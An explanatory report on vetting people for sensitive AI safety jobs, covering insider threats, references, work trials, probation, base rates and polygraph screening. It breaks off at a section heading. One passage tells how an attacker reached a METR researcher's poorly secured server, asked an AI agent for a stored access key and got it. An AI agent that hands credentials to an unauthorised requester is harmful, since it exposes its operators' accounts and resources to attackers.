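# Vetting Judgment and Trustworthiness When Hiring for Sensitive AI Safety Roles

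## Sensitive roles and the methods used to vet people for them

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People in the field work at the companies that build those systems, at government institutes, and at nonprofits that test the systems from outside. Some hold a *sensitive role*, a job in which they could do serious harm by leaking, stealing, lying or judging badly. *Vetting* is any inquiry, before or after hiring, into whether an employer can trust a person with a role. Employers fear the *insider*, a person with legitimate access who misuses it, on purpose or through carelessness.

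### What a poor choice could cost

Some safety researchers at companies that train their own models, such as those in OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* role, look for unsafe behaviour in base models, which have been through only the first stage of training and have not yet been taught to refuse dangerous requests. This work may give them access to a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, wrote in 2024 that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

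The same researcher also carries know-how, which can't be secured on a server. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a rival who learned the methods could save years. At a workshop held for the paper, security and AI experts ranked human routes highest among the ways such knowledge might get out: bribery, extortion, seduction, agents applying for jobs, and staff letting something slip in conversation. These are expert opinions about what is feasible, and nobody has a count of actual leaks to compare them with.

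Evaluators test what a model can do, and some test for abilities that would help a person build a weapon. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advertised such a post in 2026, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. The job is to measure what specialised biological models, including ones that design proteins, could enable, and whether technical safeguards can limit their dangerous capabilities. A leaked result could steer an attacker towards the most useful model. Senior officials also act on the results, so one that the evaluator slanted or misread could leave ministers reassured about a model that should have alarmed them, even if nothing leaked. Outside evaluators sometimes get very deep access too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes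 a range of access from typing questions into a model to reading its weights and training data. It distinguishes deliberate exploitation from unintentional compromise, and warns that unintentional compromise can also do severe damage.

A policy adviser who never works with a model may still hold secrets, because companies tell trusted outsiders about release dates, training methods and internal incidents. METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, sorts its data into four grades of sensitivity and puts this kind of information in the highest, above the outputs of unreleased models (METR, 2026). A careless remark could reveal a company's plans to a competitor. It could also make every company warier of talking to outsiders, which would hurt evaluators who had done nothing wrong. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over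 what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic eventually gave six METR staff roughly the access its own risk assessors have, but withheld customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

### Discretion, honesty, stability and judgment

These jobs call for four qualities that people tend to run together under the word "trustworthy".

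*Discretion* means following the rules on handling information. In a February account of how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) warns its staff about slips that even a loyal person could make. One is putting a sensitive detail in the title of a calendar event, which then appears on the display outside the meeting room. Another is confirming that METR does *not* have access to some model, because a listener who hears enough denials can work out by elimination which models it does have.

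*Honesty* means not deceiving the employer, colleagues or the people who rely on the work. *Stability* means acting reliably under strain, such as exhaustion, debt, anger at a manager or a threat. It concerns conduct, and many people with a medical diagnosis are stable. *Judgment* means deciding well where no rule applies. UK AISI's advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* has a requirement headed "Discretion and judgement in a sensitive domain", which says the candidate must be comfortable within classified constraints and able to trade off openness, security and pace. Rules can settle the constraints, but the person has to decide most of the trade-offs.

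Someone can have one of these qualities and lack another. In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server that also stored one of METR's access keys. The researcher had put the server behind a login, but the software, which an AI tool had largely written, had a flaw that silently turned the login off. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR's account neither reports nor suggests any dishonesty by the researcher. Whether the lapse was one of discretion or of judgment depends on how clear the rules were. METR afterwards "clarified and expanded" its policy on keeping credentials on outside machines, which suggests the rules had left some room for interpretation. A decision about access limited the damage, since the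 researcher held no keys to unreleased models for the attacker to take.

An untrustworthy person with good judgment is more frightening than a trustworthy person without it. A spy needs excellent discretion, and may also be calm and shrewd. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. No court has ruled on the charge yet, and OpenAI has found no sign that the engineer took weights or source code. If the charge is true, the engineer had the patience and care that a sensitive role demands and used them against OpenAI.

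### The usual order of hiring

Employers who want evidence on all four qualities have a fairly standard set of methods, used roughly in this order: application, work test, interview, references, work trial, background check and probation. Few employers use all of them. METR's *Careers* page, for example, lists some combination of a code screen, take-home work tests, technical interviews, behavioural interviews and an in-person work trial of about two days. METR pays candidates for the tests and the trial.

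The application is a first, limited test of honesty, and it works only if the employer checks the claims in the CV. UK AISI tells applicants that every example they give must be true and their own, and that it may withdraw an application that presents other people's experience, or experience invented by AI, as the candidate's.

A **work test** is a task of a few hours that imitates the job. METR's code screen presumably tests little besides skill. A better-designed task can also test judgment. UK AISI gives would-be programme managers a take-home exercise meant to test "programme management judgement in context", and a serving programme manager then discusses the answers with them. Work tests can show hardly anything about discretion because they contain no real secrets.

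Technical interviews test knowledge. Behavioural interviews cover non-technical skills, typically by asking candidates how they handled real situations, which could reveal judgment and perhaps stability. Their weakness is that the employer relies on candidates' own accounts of their past. UK AISI's behavioural interview for the programme manager role covers stakeholder management, prioritisation and team dynamics. Discretion is a stated requirement of the job, but it is not a stated subject of any interview stage.

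**References.** Former managers and colleagues have watched the candidate for months or years, under deadlines and after failures, so in principle they can speak to all four qualities, though they may not tell an employer everything they know. Employers sometimes also seek an *informal reference*, an opinion from someone the candidate did not name, often without the candidate knowing. METR states in its confidentiality account that it runs both reference and background checks during hiring, although its careers page does not list references among the steps.

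In a **work trial**, the candidate does paid work alongside the team for anything from two days to several months before a final offer. The team sees how the candidate treats colleagues, takes correction and handles unclear tasks, which is evidence of judgment and, in longer trials, of stability. METR's trials used to be longer, and an earlier hiring page described a final trial of a few weeks. A two-day trial is much easier for a candidate who already has a job, but almost anyone can stay on good behaviour for that long. Employers also sensibly keep secrets from trial workers, so they can't observe how candidates handle confidential information.

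A **background check** searches records such as identity, employment, criminal history and finances. These can expose a lie on the CV or a past theft, and heavy debts may hint at future strain. UK AISI requires a criminal record check, and civil service employers also search a register of officials who were dismissed for internal fraud or would have been had they not resigned. Officials on the register are barred from the civil service for five years, but it misses anyone whose fraud went undetected. OpenAI tells applicants it believes a criminal history may bear on their ability to protect hardware and keep information confidential. The same wording appears in its adverts for quite different jobs, so it reveals little about how the company weighs any particular record.

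A *security clearance* is a government's decision, after a more thorough version of the same inquiry, that a person may see classified information. UK AISI requires one for both of its chemical and biological posts, and OpenAI hires staff to manage clearances for its classified work, under titles such as *Personnel Security Specialist*.

**Probation** is a first period after hiring in which the employer can end the job more easily. It may be the most informative stage for judging discretion, because the new employee now has real access and real secrets. METR gives each newcomer one-to-one confidentiality training with live mock questioning, in which a colleague presses for sensitive facts and the newcomer practises deflecting. Although METR presents this as training, it is the only step METR has described in which anyone watches a person try to keep a secret, and it comes after hiring.

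The early, cheap steps in hiring mostly measure skill and some judgment. Evidence about honesty, discretion and stability comes late, from what other people remember about the candidate, from records or from time on the job.

### What employers find hard to find

Published surveys of the field focus on skill and experience. In 2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, surveyed 38 people who run leading organisations in AI safety. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that the leaders found it hardest to find strong chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the AI field. None of these profiles describes trustworthiness, but this doesn't show that the leaders had plenty of trustworthy applicants. The question invited answers about profiles,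 and an employer can count Mandarin speakers in a pile of applications far more easily than discreet people. The summary comes closest to character in its advice to publish work openly, which respondents valued partly as a sign that a candidate is "reasonable".

BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, similarly heard from more than ten hiring managers that people who can lead work independently and care deeply about AI risk are scarce (*We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*).

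Chief of staff is the hardest job to fill, and also one where work samples help least in vetting candidates. Few jobs expose a person to more secrets. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes some chiefs of staff who sit in on most of an executive's meetings and run the executive's inbox. Researchers can point to their papers, but a good manager's decisions are hard to see in other people's output, so employers often turn to referrals from people they trust.

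### Validity, base rate and false positive

Whether any of these methods works is partly a question of numbers, and three terms come up constantly.

*Validity* is the correlation between a measure an employer takes before hiring and the person's later behaviour at work. It ranges from 0, where the measure is useless, to 1, where it ranks people perfectly. The behaviour that matters here is *misconduct*, which is dishonest or rule-breaking behaviour such as theft, leaking or sabotage. Psychologists call it counterproductive work behaviour.

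Suppose an employer interviews 200 candidates, scores each one for reliability, hires them all, and some years later ranks them by how well they behaved. If the interview scores and later behavior have a correlation of 0.3 and both follow a bell curve, about 60 of the 100 people with the higher interview scores will land in the better-behaved half, as will about 40 of the 100 with the lower scores. Chance alone would put 50 from each group there. The interview is therefore somewhat informative, and the gain adds up across hundreds of hires.

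This is less reassuring when judging a single candidate. If someone scored better than five out of six of the other candidates, the best single guess is that they will behave better than about 62 in 100 colleagues, and there is still a chance of nearly four in ten that they will behave worse than average.

The example splits people into halves, but people who would commit serious misconduct do not make up half of a workforce. The *base rate* is the share of a group, before any screening, that would do what the employer is screening for. If 5 people in a pool of 1,000 applicants would leak secrets, the base rate is 0.5%. A *false positive* is a trustworthy person whom the screen wrongly flags, so if it flags 50 of the other 995 applicants, it has produced 50 false positives.

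When an employer wrongly rejects someone, that person loses a job and the employer loses a good candidate, which does the most harm where candidates are already few. The employer also has no ordinary way to discover the mistake. It finds out about some of the leakers it hired, but it never sees how the people it rejected would have behaved in the job.

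## Why rare misconduct is hard to screen for

An employer can still estimate how often a screen's warnings are wrong if it knows the base rate, the *detection rate* (the share of would-be offenders the screen flags) and the *false-positive rate* (the share of trustworthy people it flags).

### Working backwards from a flag

Suppose 5 of an employer's 1,000 hires would one day commit a serious breach, such as leaking a model's weights. A screen that flags 80% of those 5 and 10% of the other 995 flags about 104 people. Only 4 of them, or about 4%, would commit a breach. About 896 people pass, including one who would, so the rate is about 0.11% among those who pass, compared with 0.5% among all hires.

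The general formula follows from the same counting. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate:

share of flagged people who are guilty = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If 1 in 200 people is guilty, and a screen flags 80% of guilty people and 10% of trustworthy ones, then the guilty people it flags make up 0.4% of the whole group and the trustworthy people it flags by mistake make up 9.95%. The chance that a flagged person is guilty is therefore 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.0995), or 3.9%. This is Bayes' rule, and *Bayes' Rule for Clinicians* (Westbury, 2010) explains the algebra for readers with little background in probability. Odds give the same answer more quickly. Before the screen, the odds are 199 to 1 against a person being guilty. A guilty person is eight times as likely as a trustworthy one to be flagged, so a flag divides those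 odds by eight, to about 25 to 1 against.

Hiring only people who pass the screen would cut the risk by more than three quarters, but anyone who takes a particular flag as proof of bad character will be wrong about 25 times out of 26. A flagged person is not 80% likely to be a leaker just because the screen catches 80% of leakers, though the two are easy to confuse. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* credits two Minnesota psychologists with noticing, in the 1950s, that their own colleagues tended to make this mistake.

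Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test must produce more correct decisions than the base rate alone would, not just beat chance. The invented screen falls well short of this standard. An employer that ignored it and trusted everyone would judge 995 people in 1,000 correctly, while one that followed it would judge 900 correctly. (This counts rejecting a good candidate and hiring a thief as equal mistakes, which few employers would accept.) Meehl and Rosen also complained that base rates were "virtually never reported", so readers could not tell whether most published tests met the standard. AI safety employers have the same problem because they have no count of leaks.

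Suppose 5 of 1,000 people are guilty, and a screen catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the innocent. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.4%, or four mistakes in 995 people. *Detecting Infrequent Deception* (1987) uses similar equations to conclude that finding rare liars takes far more accuracy than even the strongest supporters of lie-detection methods claimed for them. *Advancing the assessment of automated deception detection systems* (2019) shows that ignoring the base rate makes automated systems look more accurate and useful than they are when malicious intent is rare.

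The invented screen is also more accurate than a real one is likely to be. If scores and conduct again follow bell curves, a measure with a validity of 0.3 that flags the worst-scoring 100 of the 1,000 would catch, on average, between one and two of the five people whose conduct would be worst. If those five are the guilty ones, fewer than 2% of the flagged people are guilty.

### Adding a second screen

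The employer could reduce false alarms by giving the 104 flagged people a second screen with the same error rates and rejecting only those who fail both. If the two screens make their mistakes independently, the second one flags 3.2 of the 4 guilty people and about 10 of the 99.5 trustworthy ones. About 24% of the people who fail both screens are then guilty, compared with about 4% of those who fail the first. But the employer now misses nearly two of the five guilty people instead of one.

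An employer more worried about leakers could instead reject anyone who fails *either* screen. That would catch 4.8 of the 5 on average, but it would also reject 189 trustworthy people.

| Rule for rejecting | Guilty people caught (of 5) | Trustworthy people rejected (of 995) | Guilty share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one screen | 4 | about 100 | 4% |
| Fails both of two independent screens | 3.2 | about 10 | 24% |
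| Fails either of two independent screens | 4.8 | about 189 | 2.5% |
| Fails both, but the second repeats the first | 4 | about 100 | 4% |

The last row shows the most worrying case, in which the second screen makes exactly the same mistakes as the first. It flags the same 104 people, so the employer learns nothing. Two referees from one circle of friends may come close to this. If both heard the same story about a quarrel in a shared house, the second referee will confirm the first, and the employer will feel much surer despite having only one story to go on. Partial overlap also makes the second screen much less useful. If the second referee wrongly doubts half of the trustworthy people whom the first wrongly doubted, instead of a tenth, about 50 of them stay on the list and only 6% of the people on it are guilty.

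The same thing happens with praise. A dishonest candidate who has charmed the whole circle will get two warm references, and rejecting anyone whom either referee flags will work no better than asking a single referee.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviews the use of lie detectors to vet government staff, describes how seeing earlier verdicts affects examiners. If several examiners each judge a chart alone, they will disagree, but the average of their judgments will be better than one judgment. They will agree more if each sees the previous verdicts first, but will probably be less accurate. An employer can apply this to references by asking referees separately and choosing people who know the candidate from different jobs.

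### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses the charts to judge whether the answers are truthful. US law bars most private employers from using it, but government agencies have used it to screen thousands of staff for a handful of spies, which makes it a good real-world test of the arithmetic of screening for rare misconduct.

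The National Research Council measured polygraph accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, mostly from students, military trainees and other volunteers, and 0.89 across seven sets of real case files. A score of 0.86 does not mean that 86% of verdicts are right. The middle half of all the results ran from 0.81 to 0.91. At a setting that wrongly accused about 10% of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100% across studies.

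The council thought even these figures were too high, because laboratory subjects had little to lose and, in the case files, the examiner often knew the evidence beforehand. Nearly all the studies also concerned a specific event, such as a mock theft. Vetting has no such event, so the examiner has to ask questions such as "have you ever revealed classified information?", and an honest person may not be sure of the answer. The council expected accuracy in screening to be lower still, and found very little direct evidence about it.

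The National Research Council then made a calculation that favoured the polygraph by assuming an index of 0.90, more than it believed a real test would reach. It imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. The examiner can choose how suspicious a chart must look before the person fails, and the Council worked out the result at two settings.

| Setting | Employees who fail | Spies among them | Loyal employees among them | Spies who pass |
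|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 1,606 | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Spare loyal employees | 41 | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the suspicious setting, the test catches eight of the ten spies but also fails 1,598 loyal employees, so about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. The lenient setting misses eight of the ten spies even though it classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, a lower rate than the 99.9% achieved by declaring everyone loyal. If the test's accuracy index were 0.80 instead of 0.90, catching eight spies would mean failing more than 3,600 loyal employees.

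Rare misconduct is hard to screen for mainly because so few of the people tested are guilty. The National Research Council compared the same polygraph test, with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold set to catch half the liars, in two situations. Among criminal suspects who are 50% likely to be guilty based on other evidence, a person who fails is 81% likely to be lying. Among employees of whom one in 1,000 is lying, a person who fails is 0.4% likely to be lying. A police officer and a security chief could therefore form opposite views of the polygraph even if both report their experience accurately.

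Common kinds of misconduct are easier to screen for than rare ones. The council guessed that telling secrets to a spouse or friend is far more common than espionage. If 50 of the 1,000 hires in the invented example would talk carelessly, and a screen could detect that tendency at the same rates, about 30% of the people it flagged would be real cases. Vetting for indiscretion may therefore be more useful than vetting for spies, though each case does less harm.

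The council advised agencies that insisted on polygraph screening to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further, and never as grounds for dismissal by itself. Doctors similarly follow a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, but the council could find no equivalent of the biopsy for a failed polygraph. At the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, further investigation almost always cleared the person unless they had confessed. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the department later shrank its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. Testing fewer people reduces the total number of false accusations but doesn't make any one accusation more likely to be true, as the council had pointed out about a similar proposal for the FBI.

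### Deterrence and access

These calculations assume a fixed group of candidates, but a screen can change who applies. A person who was fired for theft may not apply to an employer known to call every former manager. The National Research Council thought the polygraph probably had some deterrent effect of this kind and also prompted confessions, but it found no direct scientific evidence for either. The effect depends on what people believe about the test. The council knew of no evidence that a working polygraph prompts more confessions than a fake one that the subject believes is real.

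Deterrence also makes a screen's record look worse. If its reputation kept three of the five guilty people away and honest applicants took their places, the guilty share of those flagged would fall from 4% to under 2%, even though the employer was safer. So an employer can't judge a screen only by the share of its flags that turn out to be justified. A low share isn't proof of deterrence either, because a useless screen produces one too. Honest people may also stay away from an employer that might wrongly accuse them, which the council listed among the drawbacks.

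A bigger omission is access. In the invented example, the screen wrongly flags about 100 trustworthy people and still leaves one guilty person among the 896 who pass. If the employer had skipped the screen and given only 200 of the 1,000 hires access to the weights, chosen without regard to character, one guilty person would have had access on average, the same as with the screen, and nobody would have been accused of anything. Doing both would lower the average to about 0.2. Access limits also help against a careless insider or one who turns bad years after hiring, whom no pre-hire screen could be expected to spot. However, they slow people down, and some jobs can't be done without the weights.

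A commission on security at the Energy Department's laboratories, headed by John Hamre, recommended changes to management and technology that would make espionage harder to carry out and easier to notice. The National Research Council welcomed anything that reduced reliance on screening. It was especially worried that officials at several agencies seemed to believe that a person who passed the polygraph was "cleared", which could tempt them to relax other precautions. In the invented example, passing makes a person about four and a half times less likely to be guilty, so an employer that then gave five times as many people access to the model weights would lose the whole gain.

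### When it makes sense to reject innocent people

In the early 1990s, psychologists disagreed over whether false positives matter in hiring. In *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) "Predicting infrequent behavior"*, Martin and Terris argued that a high false-positive rate is generally a bad reason to discard a valid hiring test. Suppose 1,000 equally able people apply for 50 posts. The employer must turn away 950 whatever it does, so choosing the 50 from those who pass cuts the expected number of guilty hires from 0.25 to about 0.06 without rejecting anyone extra. In *Misconceptions in Martin and Terris's (1991) "Predicting Infrequent Behavior"*, Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel (1993) replied that whether false positives matter depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome. Their reply seems the better guide for sensitive roles, because applicants are seldom equally able.

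In the example, the flagged group has about 25 trustworthy people for each guilty one, so rejecting everyone flagged is rational if hiring one guilty person would do more than 25 times as much harm as turning away one trustworthy person. For people who failed two independent screens, about three times as much harm is enough. An appendix to the National Research Council's review gives the general rule, which weights each error by the harm it does and by how common each kind of person is, and warns that these harms are rarely known.

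For a post with direct access to the weights of a leading model, a ratio above 25 is easy to believe, and an employer could reasonably turn someone down on a doubt that is probably unfounded. The employer should remember that the doubt is probably unfounded and not come to believe that the person is a leaker. For a post that involves no secrets, the same flag should count for very little.

The harm from wrongly rejecting a candidate depends mostly on how good the next candidate is. The National Research Council compared a nuclear physicist with an airport baggage screener. Losing the physicist hurts both sides more, because the employer will struggle to find a replacement and the physicist will struggle to find another job. Many AI safety jobs are like the physicist's. If only 20 people can run a certain kind of biological evaluation, a screen with a 10% false-positive rate will wrongly flag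 about two of them. Hiring someone weaker also creates a safety risk, because that person may miss a dangerous capability that the rejected candidate would have found.

In a large industry, a candidate rejected by mistake could go to another employer, whose screen would make different mistakes. In a small field, the next employer may well call the same referees, and then one unfounded doubt can keep a person out of most of the jobs that use their skills. Instead of rejecting a candidate it has doubts about, an employer can often hire them into a job with less access. That reduces the harm the person could do, perhaps enough that those doubts no longer justify turning them away.

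## What employers report about references and work trials

Hiring managers in AI safety, and in the philanthropy that funds much of it, have published a handful of candid accounts of how they choose people. These accounts describe what it was like to use each method and what the managers thought of it afterwards, but they don't include counts of how often the people hired lied or leaked information.

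### Open Philanthropy's three-month trial

Open Philanthropy, a funder whose causes include the risks of advanced AI, advertised in February 2018 for research analysts to study questions such as how well its past grants had worked. *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes the hiring round. Applicants went through a CV screen, three paid remote work tests, and usually a remote interview. Open Philanthropy then invited 17 people to a three-month in-person trial starting in September, and 12 took part.

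The trialists received a salary, health insurance and help with housing and moving. Those who got no offer also received three months of severance pay. Nearly all of them worked on one large project, an evaluation of how much good the funder's farm animal welfare programme was likely to do, and each had at least one other project closer to their own speciality. Four of the 12 got jobs. Open Philanthropy hired a fifth analyst without a trial because that person's work tests were outstanding. Choosing the four may have cost as much as 60 months of pay, with 36 for the trial and up to 24 in severance for the other eight.

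In most cases the staff didn't feel they had "a good read" on who would suit the job until roughly two months into the trial, although every trialist had already done well on the tests. Muehlhauser doubted that they could get one in much less than four to six weeks. He thought this was partly because much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy, so nobody could show a trialist a finished example or say exactly what a good one looked like. An employer with better-defined work might need less time.

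The trialists reported more stress than the staff had expected, and the lack of guides and examples left them unsure how they would be judged. This is also a problem for vetting, because someone who is curt or defensive while working beside 11 other candidates under unstated criteria may be steady in the job.

The work tests had faults too. Some came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over years, and the staff found these fair and reliable but not much like the job. A new test that simulated evaluating a grant was closer to the job but may have rewarded people who already knew certain ideas. In a small field, such a test partly measures how long someone has been involved. It may also have inflated another of Muehlhauser's findings, that 90% of the 58 applicants who did best on the tests had heard of the job through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks.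 None came from cold outreach. He gave no matching figure for the whole applicant pool, so we can't tell from the 90% whether insiders were better candidates or just more numerous.

The two-month figure is the staff's sense of when they became confident. Nobody checked it against how the five hires later performed, and Open Philanthropy had no comparison group, such as analysts hired on tests alone, apart from the one person who skipped the trial. The staff's confidence was also about whether someone could do this kind of research. Muehlhauser did not report whether the trial revealed anyone to be dishonest or indiscreet, and a project on farm animals seems unlikely to have done so.

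### Shorter tests and the effect of language models

Open Philanthropy now operates as Coefficient Giving, and its usual hiring process no longer includes a long trial. It lists an application, a first screen, one or two paid work tests, interviews, reference checks and an offer. A test might take a candidate five hours, and grading a full round might take staff a week. Staff grade most tests without knowing who wrote them. Some candidates withdraw after seeing a test because they realise they would dislike the work, and the recruiters count this as a success.

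Phil Zealley, who leads recruiting at Coefficient Giving, explains in *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) that language models have made writing harder to assess. His team is therefore putting more effort into testing skills that models can't easily copy, such as judgment in complex situations, and is experimenting with video and other formats. But there are fewer and fewer such skills, and an answer written at home may show the judgment of whichever model the candidate consulted. A later test in the office, which Coefficient Giving sometimes uses, seems more reliable.

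Unlike a work trial, a remote test that forbids AI help lets candidates cheat with little risk. That makes it a small test of honesty, but the employer usually can't tell who cheated.

Blind grading prevents favouritism by hiding who the candidate is, so vetting the person is left to the interviews and references. Coefficient Giving looks for four "operating values" in everyone it hires: ownership, openness, calibration and inclusiveness. Calibration, which includes being clear about what one doesn't know, is close to honesty. Discretion is not on the list, and openness, which the organisation defines partly as constantly sharing new information, works against it. These values may suit a funder better than an evaluator that holds a company's unreleased results.

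Other employers have kept trials but made them short, as METR did with its two-day trial. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, advertised a *Research Engineer* job with a 72-minute programming assessment, two interviews, and then a paid trial of up to one week. If Muehlhauser's estimate held for these jobs, both trials would end long before staff could judge a candidate reliably. It may not hold, since a team can probably judge an engineer's code faster than an analyst's views on which causes deserve money.

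### Why a trial shows ability better than honesty

In 1988 the psychologists Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli distinguished two kinds of job performance. *Maximum performance* is what people do when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep it up only briefly. *Typical performance* is what they do over a long period when they aren't aware of being watched and nobody has told them to make a special effort. These are two ends of a scale, and most working days fall somewhere in between. Nearly everyone tries hard under maximum conditions, so the remaining differences between people are mostly in ability. Typical performance depends on both ability and how people choose to use it.

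Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, tested whether ability and motivation predicted teamwork among 167 business students at a Canadian university. Classmates anonymously rated each student's usual teamwork during the first term and their teamwork in a single five-day period, which served as the maximum condition. The researchers measured ability by students' knowledge of teamwork and skill at it. To measure motivation, they interviewed 79 of the students about past choices and what they would do in imagined situations. Ability predicted teamwork under both conditions, but motivation predicted only typical teamwork.

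The participants were students, the study was about teamwork, and the researchers themselves called five days a weak version of the maximum condition. Still, a work trial closely fits the description of maximum performance, and honesty and discretion depend almost entirely on choice rather than ability, since nearly anyone can keep a secret for a week. In an earlier study of the same kind, Klehe and Latham found that both sorts of interview question predicted typical teamwork better than maximum teamwork, so a good interview may reveal something about everyday conduct that a trial does not.

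Work trials also don't test how people respond to temptation. The trialist has no access to model weights, no offer from a rival company and no grudge against a manager. An employee who leaks documents in their third year, after a bitter dispute over credit for a paper, may have been entirely sincere during the trial, in which case even a perfect observer would have seen nothing wrong. Trials can therefore miss people who become untrustworthy later, as well as liars who can act well for two weeks.

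Jacob Kaplan-Moss, who writes about hiring, argues that work samples measure skills, while references are the "last line of defense against hiring jerks". References draw on hundreds of ordinary days, so they describe the typical performance that an employer wants to know about.

### Designing a trial to show conduct

A trial can still reveal some conduct if the task gives candidates occasion to show it. Evaluating a farm animal programme gives a candidate few chances to hide a mistake or guard a secret, so an employer has to build those chances into the trial.

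To see whether someone admits errors, the employer could supply data with a fault that comes to light only after the candidate has sent in a first result. Staff can then check whether the candidate tells them the earlier number was wrong or quietly changes it in the final report. The employer could also set a task slightly too big for the time available and look at whether the report states what the candidate left undone. In both cases staff must know the facts beforehand, or they will reward whoever writes most confidently.

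To test how a candidate handles confidential material, the employer could give them an invented document with written rules about who may see it, then have a colleague from outside the project ask about it over lunch. METR already puts new staff through similar mock questioning, and an employer could do the same during the trial. The employer should warn candidates that the trial will include confidentiality exercises, since testing them secretly is a poor start to a relationship that depends on trust, and word would get round anyway.

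The warning makes the exercise a test of maximum performance, so failing it is more informative than passing. Someone who lets a detail slip while trying hard not to will probably do it again when tired. Passing shows that a candidate understands the rules and can follow them for an afternoon, which is useful to know but is weak evidence of how they will behave in their third year on the job.

A candidate's response to criticism is the easiest thing to test in a work trial. Halfway through, the staff give written comments on a draft, and at the end they check what the candidate did with each one. They don't need to plant mistaken comments, because reviewers make enough real mistakes. A good candidate acts on the valid comments and politely gives reasons for rejecting the rest. One who accepts every comment might worry an employer as much as one who gets defensive, because an outsider could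 also persuade someone in a sensitive role to do them a favour.

The staff also need to record what they see in a comparable form. In Klehe and Latham's study, classmates rated 13 specific behaviours, such as coordinating upcoming work with the people involved in it, from "almost never" to "almost always". An employer could show candidates a similar list on the first day, which would have addressed one of the complaints at Open Philanthropy. It could also ask office managers and junior staff for ratings, since candidates are less likely to try to impress people with no say in the decision. No employer seems to have published results from exercises like these, so the case for them rests on reasoning alone.

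### Trials compared with probation

Performance during probation is closer to typical than performance in most trials, because probation lasts longer and involves the real job. It is still not fully typical, because new employees know that the employer can easily dismiss them.

Ichino and Riphahn (2004), in *Absenteeism and employment protection*, followed 858 new employees of a large Italian bank through their first year. The bank could dismiss them at will for the first three months, after which Italian law protected them strongly. Sick leave rose from 0.68% of their working time during probation to 1.50% afterwards, or from roughly one and a half days to three and a half days per full working year. The rise remained after the researchers controlled for the season, the branch and any gradual change with time in the job. Riphahn and Thalmaier (1999), in *Behavioral Effects of Probation Periods*,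 found a similar jump among white-collar and public-sector workers in Germany, where probation for office staff typically lasts six months. Their evidence is weaker because they looked only at whether a person had missed at least one day in the year. They didn't use the number of days, partly because people might have misremembered it.

The same people were absent more often once their jobs were safe. Some of the extra absence was probably healthy, since people on probation may go to work when they are ill, and taking a sick day is much less serious than leaking information. Still, an employer that opens its most sensitive systems to a person on the day probation ends is relying on conduct from the months when that person had most reason to behave well. Widening access gradually, well past that date, would be more sensible. Formal probation matters less in the United States, where employers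 can mostly dismiss people at any point, so employees often have no single date after which their jobs are safe.

Trials also put more of the risk on the candidate than probation does. Someone on probation has a job that the employer expects to last, while someone on a trial has only a chance of one, and two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's trialists didn't get it. Someone with a permanent job usually has to resign to spend three months elsewhere. Severance helps for a while but doesn't restore the old job, so a person with children or a mortgage might reasonably decline. Muehlhauser noted that fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew, and thought Open Philanthropy might have lost fewer good people than it had feared. But that percentage covers everyone who applied, and most applicants were never invited to the trial. Of the 17 who were, five did not take part. One may have been the analyst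 hired directly, and Muehlhauser didn't say why the others didn't participate. People who couldn't consider a trial may never have applied.

Visa rules also keep some candidates out of work trials. About 40% of all applicants in that round, and 30% of the best 58, said they would need a visa to work in the United States, and Open Philanthropy found visas fairly hard to get in 2018. METR pays for trials "subject to visa and other restrictions". Resigning for a trial is even riskier for a foreigner whose right to stay depends on their current job than for a citizen. A trial as short as METR's avoids much of this, and FAR.AI offers to look for other ways of testing people who can't do its week-long trial. Probation handles visas better still, because the employer is sponsoring someone for a real job. But in a sensitive role, a new hire may see secrets before the employer knows them well, unless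 it withholds the most dangerous access.

### Informal references in a small field

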